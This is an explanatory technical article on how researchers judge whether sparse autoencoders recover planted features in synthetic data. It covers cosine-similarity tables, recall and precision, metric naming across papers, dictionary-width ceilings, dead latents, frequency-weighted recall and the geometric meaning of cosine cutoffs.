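# Precision, recall and cosine cutoffs for deciding whether a sparse dictionary has recovered planted features

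## Planted features, learned dictionaries and the table of cosines between them

A planted-feature experiment tests methods that break vectors down into a small number of parts. The experimenter chooses a set of directions, adds them together in varying amounts to make artificial data, and gives the method only the data. The experimenter then compares the directions the method learned with the planted ones. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks mostly apply the test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two directions coincide.

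### Why researchers plant features

At every layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Much work on interpretability (explaining in human terms what a network computes) starts from the hypothesis that an activation vector is roughly a sum of directions, called features, each corresponding to one property of the text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and found directions for Arabic script and DNA sequences, among others.

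Nobody has an independent list of that layer's features to check such findings against. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers apply afterwards. The number of features is as uncertain as their directions. The team trained dictionaries on the same layer with as few as 512 and as many as 131,072 learned units, and chose each size themselves. For this reason the literature has a separate word for the learned unit, "latent". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* because a match between latents and the network's features is what a recovery method sets out to establish.

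Indirect scores on real models also don't settle whether an SAE has recovered the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some weights frozen at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated rating of how interpretable their latents are, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. With planted features, the experimenter can compare the learned directions with the planted ones directly.

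The test is older than SAEs. In signal processing, developers of dictionary-learning algorithms generated signals from a random dictionary (in one case 50 directions in 20 dimensions, three per signal) and counted how many of those directions an algorithm recovered. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge brought the test to interpretability in 2022, in an interim research report from Conjecture, an AI safety company. They had thought it quite possible that an SAE would reproduce the data well and still miss the planted directions, but with a suitable sparsity setting and a dictionary at least as large as the planted one, the SAE recovered them almost completely.

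### The generator

The recipe for the artificial data is called the generator. In its usual form it is

x = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ,  i = 1, …, m

Here x is one artificial activation vector with n entries, the fᵢ are the m planted features (unit vectors in the same space), and aᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i in x. For any x, nearly all the aᵢ are zero. Some generators add a constant vector to every x.

Usually m is larger than n, an arrangement called superposition. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. This makes recovery difficult because infinitely many combinations of the fᵢ add up to the same x, and linear algebra alone is not enough to identify the right one. Sparsity makes the problem solvable. With three directions in a plane, for example, if only one is active at a time, every data point lies on one of three rays, which are easy to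 see in a plot. If two or three are often active together, the points spread over whole sectors of the plane and the rays are much harder to pick out.

Experimenters choose the planted directions in different ways. Conjecture drew them uniformly at random, as did Korznikov and colleagues. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a public benchmark, starts with random directions and adjusts them to reduce overlap. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) includes a test with more realistic geometry. Its planted features come from the decoder of an SAE trained on a small Gemma language model, chosen so that the cosine between any two is below 0.2. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 inputs into 8 dimensions and read the directions off its weights. The network dropped ten of the inputs, leaving 22 directions to recover.

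Generators also differ as much in how they set the strengths aᵢ. The simplest switch each feature on independently with the same probability. Conjecture's generator made some features more common than others and let some tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a hierarchy, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when a more general one such as "dog" is. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) uses the same dependence between pairs of features and varies the share of pairs that have it.

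| Experiment | Dimensions n | Planted features m | Latents M | Features active per vector, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 256 | 512 | 512 in the basic runs | about 5 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 20 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 34 |
| Bal | 8 | 32, of which 22 survive | 128 | about 1.6 |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 256 or 512 | 4 to 8 |

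The SynthSAEBench row has four planted features for every latent, so most features cannot have a latent of their own, however well the SAE is trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features, though the number of true features is unknown.

### The sparse autoencoder and its decoder directions

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns x into M numbers, the activations of the latents:

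z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so every activation zⱼ is zero or positive. The decoder then builds an approximation of x out of them:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ,  j = 1, …, M

The vector dⱼ, column j of the decoder matrix W_dec, is the latent's decoder direction. It has n entries, like a planted feature, and plays the same part in x̂ that fᵢ plays in x, so experimenters compare planted features with decoder columns. Each latent also has encoder weights, which determine when it becomes active. Bal stresses that this is a separate question from where the decoder column points.

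Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small. In the standard version the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity at a rate λ that the experimenter sets. The TopK SAE drops this penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Neither loss includes the planted features, so if the decoder columns end up near them, that is a finding about the method.

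### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of a planted feature f and a decoder direction d is

cos(f, d) = (f · d) / (‖f‖ ‖d‖)

that is, the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Dividing by the lengths is right here because the length of a decoder column carries no information about the feature. If dⱼ doubles and zⱼ halves, x̂ stays the same. Under the loss above, an SAE with no limit on column length could reduce the activity penalty without changing x̂, by making its columns longer and its activations smaller. Conjecture and Plascencia therefore both hold every column at length 1 in training. When f and d both have length 1, the cosine is f · d.

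The order of the latents is arbitrary. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum, which is the same in any order, and which latent ends up near which feature depends on the random starting weights, so latent 17 need not match feature 17. An SAE could learn all the planted features perfectly and still have its decoder columns in a different order from the columns of the planted feature matrix. The experimenter therefore has to compare every feature with every latent.

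Activations in a standard SAE are never negative, so a latent that points along −f cannot add f to the reconstruction, and a cosine of −1 is a failed match. Korznikov et al. and Plascencia therefore use the signed cosine. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, as well as Bal, take the absolute value, which treats a feature and its exact opposite as equally good matches. Recovery figures that follow different conventions may not be directly comparable.

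### The cosine table

All these comparisons make up the cosine table, which has m rows for the planted features and M columns for the latents. The entry in row i and column j is cos(fᵢ, dⱼ). In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the table has 3,200 rows and 3,200 columns, or about ten million entries. Some authors swap the rows and columns, as in Plascencia's notation, where the latent comes first.

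The largest entry in a row is that planted feature's best cosine, which we use to judge whether the feature was found. The column containing that entry identifies the nearest latent. The largest entry in a column is that latent's best cosine, which we use to judge whether the latent corresponds to any planted feature.

Many published scores use only the rows of the table, one for each planted feature. Conjecture's measure, mean max cosine similarity, is the average of the features' highest cosines. Conjecture noted in its report that this average is unaffected by redundant copies of a feature in the dictionary. It is also unaffected by a latent that isn't close to any feature, as long as each feature has another latent closer to it.

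Dead latents, which never activate on any data, still have decoder columns and therefore columns in the table. Plascencia calls a latent live if its activation exceeds 10⁻⁸ on at least one evaluation vector, and includes only live latents in some counts. Anyone who publishes a number that involves columns should state whether it includes dead latents.

### A four-feature example

A small case shows all of this at once. Four planted features f1, f2, f3 and f4 lie in a space of six dimensions. They have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they can serve as the first four axes; e5 and e6 are the two spare axes, which the generator never uses. Suppose that an SAE with six latents has learned these decoder directions:

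- d1 = f1
- d2 = 0.95 f1 + 0.31 e5
- d3 = 0.93 f2 + 0.37 e6
- d4 = (f3 + f4)/√2
- d5 = 0.85 f3 + 0.53 e5
- d6 = e6

All six vectors have length 1, apart from rounding. The table entry for f3 and d4, for instance, is f3 · (f3 + f4)/√2 = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | d5 | d6 | Best cosine of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| f2 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
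| f3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| f4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Best cosine of the latent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0 | |

The rows show that the dictionary contains f1 exactly and a close match to f2. The nearest latent to f3 is d5, which is not close, and the nearest to f4 is d4, which points halfway between f3 and f4. The columns show that d1 and d2 are near-copies of the same feature, d4 is a mixture of two features, and d6 matches no planted feature. The 0.95 of d2 and the 0 of d6 appear only among the six column maxima at the foot of the table, not among the four row maxima, because neither latent is the nearest one to any feature.

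Unlike in real experiments, the features in this example do not overlap, so every non-zero entry has a single obvious cause. In SynthSAEBench, the absolute cosine between a planted feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, so a latent that matches one feature perfectly will also have small non-zero entries throughout the rest of its column.

The same six latents also show why reconstruction error cannot replace the table of cosines. Take the data vector x = 2 f1 + 3 f3 + 3 f4. The dictionary contains neither f3 nor f4, yet 2 d1 + 4.24 d4 reproduces x exactly. These activations add up to 6.24, compared with 8 for a dictionary that held the planted features. If f3 and f4 always occurred together and in equal strength, the standard loss would favour d4 over two separate latents.

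A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in its data without recovering most of the planted features. In one experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, a BatchTopK SAE, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of vectors at once, explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. Plascencia's SAEs reconstructed their data almost perfectly, but the median best cosine of the planted features, averaged over the runs at each setting, was between 0.47 and 0.73.

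Such a median summarises the rows without identifying which features the SAE found. Most published results depend on identifying them, so the experimenter needs a cutoff, the cosine at or above which a feature and a latent count as matched. The example dictionary has found f3, at 0.85, only if the cutoff is 0.85 or lower. Recall and precision also depend on the cutoff. Recall is the share of features whose best cosine reaches it, and precision is the share of latents whose best cosine does.

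## Counting recovered features and matching latents

Recall is computed over the rows of the cosine table and precision over its columns, and the two can differ greatly for the same dictionary.

### Recall, precision and F1

As a formula, recall at a cutoff t is

R(t) = (1/m) · #{ i : maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ t }

The sign #{ … } stands for the number of items that meet the condition in the braces. Precision is the same count over the columns:

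P(t) = (1/M) · #{ j : maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ t }

In the four-feature example at t = 0.9, only f1 and f2 have a match, so recall is 2/4. Only d1, d2 and d3 of the six latents reach the cutoff, so precision is 3/6.

Three latents match but only two features do, because d1 and d2 both match f1. The formula for precision credits both of them, which makes it a many-to-one count. A one-to-one count would credit only one of the two and give a precision of 2/6. Under one-to-one counting, the number of matched pairs K is the numerator on both sides, so recall is K/m and precision is K/M. (The rule for forming the pairs matters most when latents duplicate or merge features.)

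F1 combines the two numbers as their harmonic mean:

F1(t) = 2 · P(t) · R(t) / (P(t) + R(t))

The example scores 0.5. With one-to-one counting the formula simplifies to 2K/(m + M), and the example scores 4/10.

Neither recall nor precision is sufficient on its own. Adding a latent adds a column to the table, which can raise a row's largest entry but never lower it, so recall never falls as latents are added. With enough random directions, every planted feature would have one within the cutoff without any learning, although the number needed grows very fast with the dimension. Precision does not account for missed features. A dictionary with one latent that coincides with one of 3,200 planted features has a precision of 1 but misses the other 3,199. A dictionary of 3,200 copies of that latent also has a precision of 1 under the many-to-one count.

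F1 is low in all these cases because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. For the single perfect latent, F1 is 2/3,201, or about 0.0006, whereas the ordinary average would be just over 0.5.

Whether precision or recall matters more depends on what the dictionary is for. Korznikov and colleagues point out that researchers mostly use SAEs one latent at a time, labeling a latent, amplifying it or switching it off, and interpreting the effect. Precision is the useful measure for that purpose because it is the chance that a given latent corresponds to a real feature. A researcher who wants to know whether the dictionary has missed any features needs recall. F1 weights the two equally and does not show which of them is low, so it is a poor substitute for reporting both.

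### The names in use

*ℓ1-K-SVD* (Mukherjee, Basu and Seelamantula, 2014), a signal processing paper that predates SAEs trained on language models, reports recall as the "atom detection rate", where an atom is a direction. In its test with 50 planted atoms in 20 dimensions, each algorithm learned 50 atoms from 1,500 noisy signals. A planted atom counted as recovered if its absolute cosine with some learned atom was above 0.99. With only 200 signals, the paper's algorithm recovered 40% of the planted atoms, and the two algorithms it was compared with recovered less than 20%.

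Mukherjee and colleagues also reported a distance, κ, which is the average of 1 − |cos| between each planted atom and the nearest learned one. Apart from the absolute value, κ is 1 minus the mean max cosine similarity that Conjecture later used. Neither measure uses a cutoff.

Other signal-processing papers refer to recovering the dictionary. For example, *Learning Dictionary From Signals under Global Sparsity Constraint* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) lists "original dictionary recovering" among the things its experiments support. A "dictionary recovery rate" is usually a recall, but the term does not specify the denominator.

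In the SAE literature, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) defines one score for planted features and one for latents. Feature Recovery Rate is the share of planted features whose absolute cosine with at least one latent is at or above a cutoff, so it is a recall. Max Cosine Similarity is a single latent's largest cosine with any planted feature. The main text uses the absolute value of the cosine for Max Cosine Similarity, but the appendix does not.

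Chen and colleagues do not fix the cutoff in advance. They find the two planted features that are closest together, measure the angle θ between them, and set

t = cos(θ/3)

A latent that reaches this cutoff is within an angle of θ/3 of the feature, where θ is the angle between the two closest planted features. Because θ/3 is less than half of θ, no latent can reach the cutoff for two features. If the closest pair has a cosine of 0.5, θ is 60 degrees and the cutoff is cos 20°, or 0.94. If all the planted features are at right angles, the cutoff drops to 0.87. For 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions, one of the paper's settings, the closest pair should have a cosine of about 0.44, so the cutoff would be near 0.93.

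The guarantee can fail when two features point in nearly opposite directions. The rule finds θ from signed cosines but matches on absolute ones, so one latent could match both features. Random directions rarely include such a pair, but the toy network that Bal trained produced several.

Bal's main score, "recovery precision", is the one most likely to mislead, because it is a recall. It measures the share of the network's 22 surviving features whose best latent has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. A TopK SAE that keeps four activations scored 1.00 on it in all three training runs. A reader who took that for ordinary precision would conclude that all 128 latents matched a feature.

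The same score also varied widely between two parts of the paper. A TopK SAE that keeps 13 activations scored 0.11 on average over three runs, or two to three features out of 22. When Bal retrained that configuration with fully deterministic settings, it recovered 18 of 22, or 0.82. Bal explains that the new pipeline converged to different weights, which changed the exact counts. But the three original runs had a spread of only 0.06, so this doesn't fully explain the change from 0.11 to 0.82.

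| Name | Used by | Counts or averages over | Cutoff | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom detection rate | Mukherjee and colleagues | planted features | 0.99, absolute | recall |
| Distance κ | Mukherjee and colleagues | planted features | none | 1 minus the average best cosine |
| Mean max cosine similarity | Conjecture | planted features | none | average best cosine of the features |
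| Recovery | Korznikov and colleagues | one planted feature | none in the definition | best cosine of a feature |
| Feature Recovery Rate | Chen and colleagues | planted features | set from the closest pair, absolute | recall |
| Max Cosine Similarity | Chen and colleagues | one latent | none | best cosine of a latent |
| Recovery precision | Bal | the 22 surviving features | 0.90, absolute | recall |

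Two metrics in the table are also easy to confuse because their names are nearly the same. Conjecture's mean max cosine similarity takes the maximum over latents and averages over features, while the Max Cosine Similarity of Chen and colleagues takes the maximum over features. Averaging the second over latents would give a precision-type score.

None of these four groups reports the share of latents that match a planted feature in its synthetic comparisons. Four papers are a small sample, but they include both the older signal-processing test and recent work on SAEs. The omission mattered little for Mukherjee and colleagues, who learned as many atoms as they had planted. At a cutoff of 0.99, one learned atom can hardly match two planted ones, so the number of learned atoms with a match was at least the number of planted atoms with a match. Precision therefore could not be lower than the atom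 detection rate. When a dictionary has many more latents than there are features, precision can be lower than recall.

Chen and colleagues count latents on real language models, which have no planted features to compare with. They train the same SAE several times from different random starts and report the share of latents in one run that have a close counterpart in every other run. This measures whether training gives consistent results, but a direction that every run learns could still be wrong.

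### How width limits the two counts

Under one-to-one counting, the number of matches K cannot exceed the number of planted features m or the number of latents M. Whatever the training method, recall is therefore at most M/m when there are fewer latents than features, and precision is at most m/M when there are fewer features than latents.

Chen and colleagues' main synthetic comparison uses a wide dictionary, with 16,384 latents for 4,096 planted features in 128 dimensions. Each of the 100,000 data vectors is the sum of three features, so each feature appears about 73 times. The comparison covers TopK SAEs at 24 values of k, from 3 to 125, and the paper's own method, Group Bias Adaptation. This method adjusts each latent's bias, the constant added before ReLU, until the latent activates about as often as a chosen target, with different targets for different groups of latents. Both methods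 reached a Feature Recovery Rate close to 1, but their one-to-one precision could not have exceeded 4,096/16,384, or 0.25, because at least 12,288 latents had no feature left to match.

SynthSAEBench has exactly the reverse proportions, and there it is recall that cannot exceed 0.25.

| Experiment | Features m | Latents M | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision | Highest possible F1 |
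|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Bal, surviving features | 22 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Plascencia, wider dictionary | 256 | 512 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows have the same F1 ceiling, 0.4, for opposite reasons. The best possible score still leaves three quarters of the latents without a feature in one experiment, and three quarters of the features without a latent in the other. When m equals M, an F1 of 0.4 is a middling result.

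Many-to-one counting removes the limit on precision but mostly preserves the limit on recall. Several latents can each receive credit for the same feature, so precision can reach 1 at any width. Recall can exceed its limit only if a latent matches several features at once, which is rarely possible at a cutoff of 0.9 when features are as far apart as those of SynthSAEBench.

Dividing K by the smaller of m and M removes the ceiling on precision, so the score can reach 1 at any width. But it also hides the unmatched latents, which are a real property of the dictionary. If an SAE has four times as many latents as features, a latent picked at random has at most a one-in-four chance of being matched one-to-one with a feature. For a language model, m is unknown, so we don't know what fraction of the latents must go unmatched.

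The ceilings also help to check scores whose definition is unclear. Korznikov and colleagues ran four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench and reported a mean max cosine similarity of 0.825 for the best TopK SAE, against 0.309 to 0.499 for the other three types. Either the dictionary was much wider than the benchmark's 4,096 latents, or the average ran over latents and is a precision-type score. With 4,096 latents, an average over all 16,384 planted features could not reach 0.825. Even if every latent matched a feature exactly, the other three quarters of the features would have best cosines of around 0.15, and the average would be about 0.36. If each latent instead pointed midway between four features, the average would be about 0.5. The paper describes the score only as the mean maximum cosine "between true and learned features", which could mean an average over either features or latents.

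### Dropped features and dead latents

Bal's recovery score counts only 22 of the 32 inputs, leaving out the ten whose weight columns the toy network had shrunk almost to zero. Those ten leave almost no trace in the activations the SAE trains on, so 22 is the sensible denominator for judging the SAE. The denominator has to be 32 when measuring how many of the inputs someone could find by studying the network.

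In Bal's deterministic rerun, the fraction of features recovered depends on whether the denominator is the 22 surviving features or all 32. The TopK SAE that keeps four activations recovered all 22 surviving features, and 24 of the full 32 (0.75) had a match at 0.90 or above. The SAE that keeps 13 activations recovered 18 of 22 (0.82) and 21 of 32 (0.66).

These totals also imply that two of the dropped features "matched" a latent in one SAE and three did in the other. Cosine similarity divides by length, so a column that has shrunk almost to nothing still has a direction, and with 128 latents in only eight dimensions, some latent may lie near that direction by chance. Leaving dropped features in the count can therefore both lower recall and add meaningless matches.

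Precision depends on whether dead latents are counted in the denominator. If d6 in the four-feature example never activates, leaving it out changes precision from 3/6 to 3/5. Dead latents can also affect recall. If d3 were dead too, f2 would still have its best cosine, 0.93, with d3, and counting over all columns would mark f2 as recovered by a latent that never contributes to a reconstruction. Counting only live latents would reduce recall from 2/4 to 1/4. Removing columns can never raise recall, but it can raise or lower precision.

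Whether precision counts all latents or only live ones matters most for wide dictionaries. Chen and colleagues report that in their synthetic test Group Bias Adaptation used about three latents per vector, the true number, and that the latents beyond those matched to features stayed largely inactive. If the SAE had one latent for each of the 4,096 features and the other 12,288 were completely dead, precision would be 0.25 over all latents and 1.00 over live ones. Because the extra latents were only largely inactive, precision over live latents would depend on how active a latent must be to count as live.

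Researchers use different rules to decide which latents to count. Plascencia counts any latent that activates above 10⁻⁸ at least once, which excludes only latents that do nothing. Korznikov and colleagues, when scoring latents on real language models, exclude those that activate on fewer than one token in a million. Chen and colleagues are stricter when they compare training runs. Because many latents rarely activate, they count only a top fraction, ranked by how strongly or how selectively the latents activate.

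### Counting features or counting activations

Recall weights every planted feature equally, no matter how often the generator uses it. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment shows how much this choice matters.

Earlier synthetic tests had mostly used about two features per dimension. The team planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions to get closer to the 32 or more latents per dimension that researchers use on language models. Features activated independently, each with a random strength drawn from a log-normal distribution. In the constant setting, every feature was active with probability 0.00625. In the variable setting, the team drew each feature's probability from a log-uniform distribution between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², so most features were rare. Both settings give about 20 active features per vector.

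The team trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, matching their width and target number of active latents to the data. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets an activation to zero unless it passes that threshold. A Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries of increasing size, trained so that the first few latents have to reconstruct the data on their own.

In the constant setting, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, though all three explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents for each vector leaves the optimizer less room to find other ways of reconstructing the data. They do not conclude that TopK is better in general, because on language models, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts did about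 as well as fully trained ones. They attribute TopK's advantage on synthetic data to the simplified set-up.

In the variable setting, the four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the planted features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, and the long tail of rare features had no match. Matryoshka found somewhat more moderately frequent features but missed some of the most frequent.

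Neither the text nor the figure caption gives a cosine cutoff for the 99.9%, the 43% or the 7–9%. The paper's recovery formula gives a cosine for each feature and contains no cutoff. The value 0.8 appears once in these results, with the count of 3 out of 3,200. It probably applies throughout, but because the paper doesn't confirm this, the 7–9% can't be compared directly with a recall measured at 0.9.

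A second way to count is to weight each feature by its rate pᵢ, the probability that it is active in a given vector:

R_w(t) = Σ pᵢ over the recovered features / Σ pᵢ over all features

This frequency-weighted recall is the share of all feature activations in the data that belong to a recovered feature. For the log-uniform rates it has a simple form. Sort the features from most to least frequent. A feature that is a fraction u of the way down the list is active with probability close to

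p(u) = 10^(−1.2 − 4.3u)

because the exponents run evenly from −1.2 to −5.5, a range of 4.3. If the recovered features are exactly the top fraction q of the list, their share of all activations is the area under this curve from 0 to q, divided by the whole area:

share = (1 − 10^(−4.3q)) / (1 − 10^(−4.3)) ≈ 1 − 10^(−4.3q)

| Share of features recovered | Number of features | Share of activations, if these are the most frequent features |
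|---|---|---|
| 7% | 224 | 50% |
| 9% | 288 | 59% |
| 43% | 1,376 | 99% |

The right-hand column is an upper limit, because the weighted share for a given number of recovered features is highest when they are the most frequent ones. The features the real SAEs recovered were close to that set but did not match it exactly. Matryoshka must be below the limit, since it missed some of the most frequent features.

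With that qualification, recovery looks much better when features are weighted by how often they are active than when each counts equally. Three of the four SAEs found fewer than 10% of the features, yet up to 10 or 12 of the roughly 20 features active in a typical vector had a matching latent. TopK missed more than 1,800 features, but these account for only about 1% of all activations.

The weighted figures also weaken the case for using explained variance as a measure of recovery. Features are independent in this experiment and their strengths come from one distribution, so a feature's share of the variance is close to its share of the activations. The three weaker SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the features they recovered carry at most 59% of it, so they must have reconstructed part of the rest from latents that point in other directions. TopK had latents for features that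 carry up to 99% of the variance, yet it explained no more than the others.

All features are equally frequent in the constant setting, so weighting by frequency doesn't change recall there. BatchTopK's recall of about 0.1% (3 of 3,200 features) is therefore stronger evidence of failure than the 7–9% in the variable setting, which partly reflects how rare many of the features were. The rarest are active in about one vector in 316,000, and about a third are active in fewer than one in 10,000. The paper does not give the number of training vectors for this experiment, so it is hard to say how often these features appeared in training.

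Whether to use weighted or unweighted recall depends on the purpose. A dictionary that covers 99% of activations is good enough for most reconstruction, but useless to someone looking for a rare concept it has left out. Weighted recall alone would hide that omission, just as unweighted recall hides how well the dictionary covers common features.

Reporting recall separately for frequent and rare features avoids the problem, and Chen and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment. They planted 384 features in 100 dimensions, made half of them rarer, and trained SAEs with 1,024 latents. When all latents had the same target frequency, recall for the rare features dropped sharply once they appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the frequent ones. When groups of latents had different target frequencies, the SAE still found a good part of the rare features when they appeared less than 0.1 times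 as often.

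## What a cosine cutoff means as an angle, a mixture and a chance event

A cosine cutoff of 0.9 can be less strict than it looks, because cosine similarity is not a percentage of agreement. How strict it is depends on the geometry of the match, how close the planted features are to one another, and the number of dimensions and latents. We calculated the conversions, bounds and chance rates below ourselves, except where we name a source.

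### Angle, distance and leakage

Take a planted feature f and a decoder direction d, both of length 1, with cosine t between them. The angle between them is arccos t. The squared distance between their tips is

‖f − d‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖d‖² − 2 f · d = 2 − 2t

A third conversion splits d into a part along f, which has length t, and a part at right angles to f. The squared lengths add up to 1, so the part at right angles has squared length 1 − t². This is the leakage, the fraction of the latent's squared length that does not lie along the feature.

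| Cutoff | Angle | Distance | Share of squared length off the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.32 | 9.8% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.45 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.63 | 36% |
| 0.70 | 45.6° | 0.77 | 51% |

Almost a fifth of a matching latent's squared length can be orthogonal to the feature at a cutoff of 0.9, and more than half can at 0.7. The distance between the tips of the two unit vectors rises steeply as the cosine falls from 1, because the cosine is nearly flat for small angles. At a cosine of 0.99, the tips are already 0.14 apart.

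The leakage also affects reconstruction. Suppose a data vector contains only f, at strength a, and only this latent is active. The best activation is t·a, which leaves a squared error of (1 − t²)a². A latent that just passes a cutoff of 0.9 therefore leaves 19% of the feature's squared length for other latents to reconstruct.

Plascencia uses a tolerance of 0.05 in three definitions, but on two scales. In the tests for a recovered feature and for a split feature (one that two or more latents match), the cosine can fall short of 1 by 0.05, so a latent can be up to 18.2 degrees away from the feature. In the test for a merged latent, the latent has to be within 0.05 of some weighted sum of two features, which puts it within 2.9 degrees of the plane they span. Measured as an angle, the tolerance for merging is about six times tighter than the other two.

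### How much of another feature a matching latent can contain

The part of d at right angles to f could be harmless, for instance if it lies along a direction that the generator never uses. It could also be another planted feature. Let d point along f + βg, where g is a second planted feature at right angles to f and β is the amount of it in the mixture. Then

cos(f, d) = 1/√(1 + β²)

and the latent passes a cutoff t whenever β is at most √(1/t² − 1), which is the tangent of the cutoff angle. That gives 0.48 at a cutoff of 0.9. Each time such a latent adds one unit of f to the reconstruction, it also adds almost half a unit of g. The sign of β makes no difference, so a latent that subtracts 0.48 of g passes too.

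When several contaminating features are at right angles to f and to one another, the bound applies to the sum of their squared amounts. At a cutoff of 0.9, ten features can each contribute 0.15, or 23 can each contribute 0.1. The cosine with f can therefore be the same for one large contaminating feature as for many small ones.

| Cutoff | Largest amount of one other feature | Largest amount of each of ten others | Two features can share a latent if their cosine is at least |
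|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

The 1.02 in the bottom row means that a latent can contain slightly more of g than of f and still count as a match for f.

The bounds shift a little if the two features overlap. When f and g have a cosine of 0.15, which is typical of nearest neighbours in SynthSAEBench, a latent passes the 0.9 cutoff with up to 0.53 of g added to f or up to 0.46 subtracted.

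These bounds matter because training can push latents off their features in a consistent direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Two were active per vector on average, and one of them, f0, tended to occur together with each of the others. An SAE that was allowed two active latents per vector learned the features correctly. When they started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents per vector, training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of f0. When f0 instead tended to be absent if the others were present, those latents took on a negative amount of it.

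The same team found that this mixing reduces the loss in a larger model with 50 planted features, 11 of them active per vector on average. With only five latents active, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that held the exact planted directions. The mixing affects every latent when too few can be active. A latent in that model that mixed in equal amounts of all 49 other features would still pass a cutoff of 0.9 with up to about 0.07 of each.

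### When one latent passes for two features

A latent can also lie between two features and match both. The best position for this is exactly halfway. If f and g have a cosine of ρ, the sum f + g has length √(2 + 2ρ), and its cosine with either feature is

(1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

Setting this equal to the cutoff gives ρ = 2t² − 1, the values in the last column of the table above. In terms of angles, one latent can match two features only if the angle between them is at most twice the cutoff angle. (Chen and colleagues' rule, which sets the cutoff angle to a third of the smallest angle between two features, excludes this by design.)

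At a cutoff of 0.70, one latent can match two features that are at right angles, because their midpoint has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.707, with each. In the four-feature example, d4 is the midpoint of f3 and f4. At 0.70 it counts as a match for f4, and recall is 4/4, although the dictionary has no latent for f4 alone. A cutoff of 0.71 excludes this match. An equal mixture of three features at right angles to one another has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so a cutoff of 0.5 would accept it for all three.

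Whether such pairs exist depends on how the experimenter chose the features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The closest two should have a cosine of about 0.48, so no latent could match two of their features at 0.9. At 0.8, the cutoff they use to count 3 recovered features, a latent halfway between two features matches both if the features' cosine is at least 0.28. Each feature has about seven neighbours that close.

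### The chance that a random latent passes

A match can also be an accident. To work out how often that happens, fix a planted feature f and draw a direction d uniformly at random in n dimensions. All possible directions form a sphere, and those within the cutoff angle of f form a cap around it. With absolute cosines, an equal cap around −f counts as well. The chance that d passes is the share of the sphere's surface that the two caps cover:

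p = P(|cos(f, d)| ≥ t) = I_{1−t²}((n − 1)/2, 1/2)

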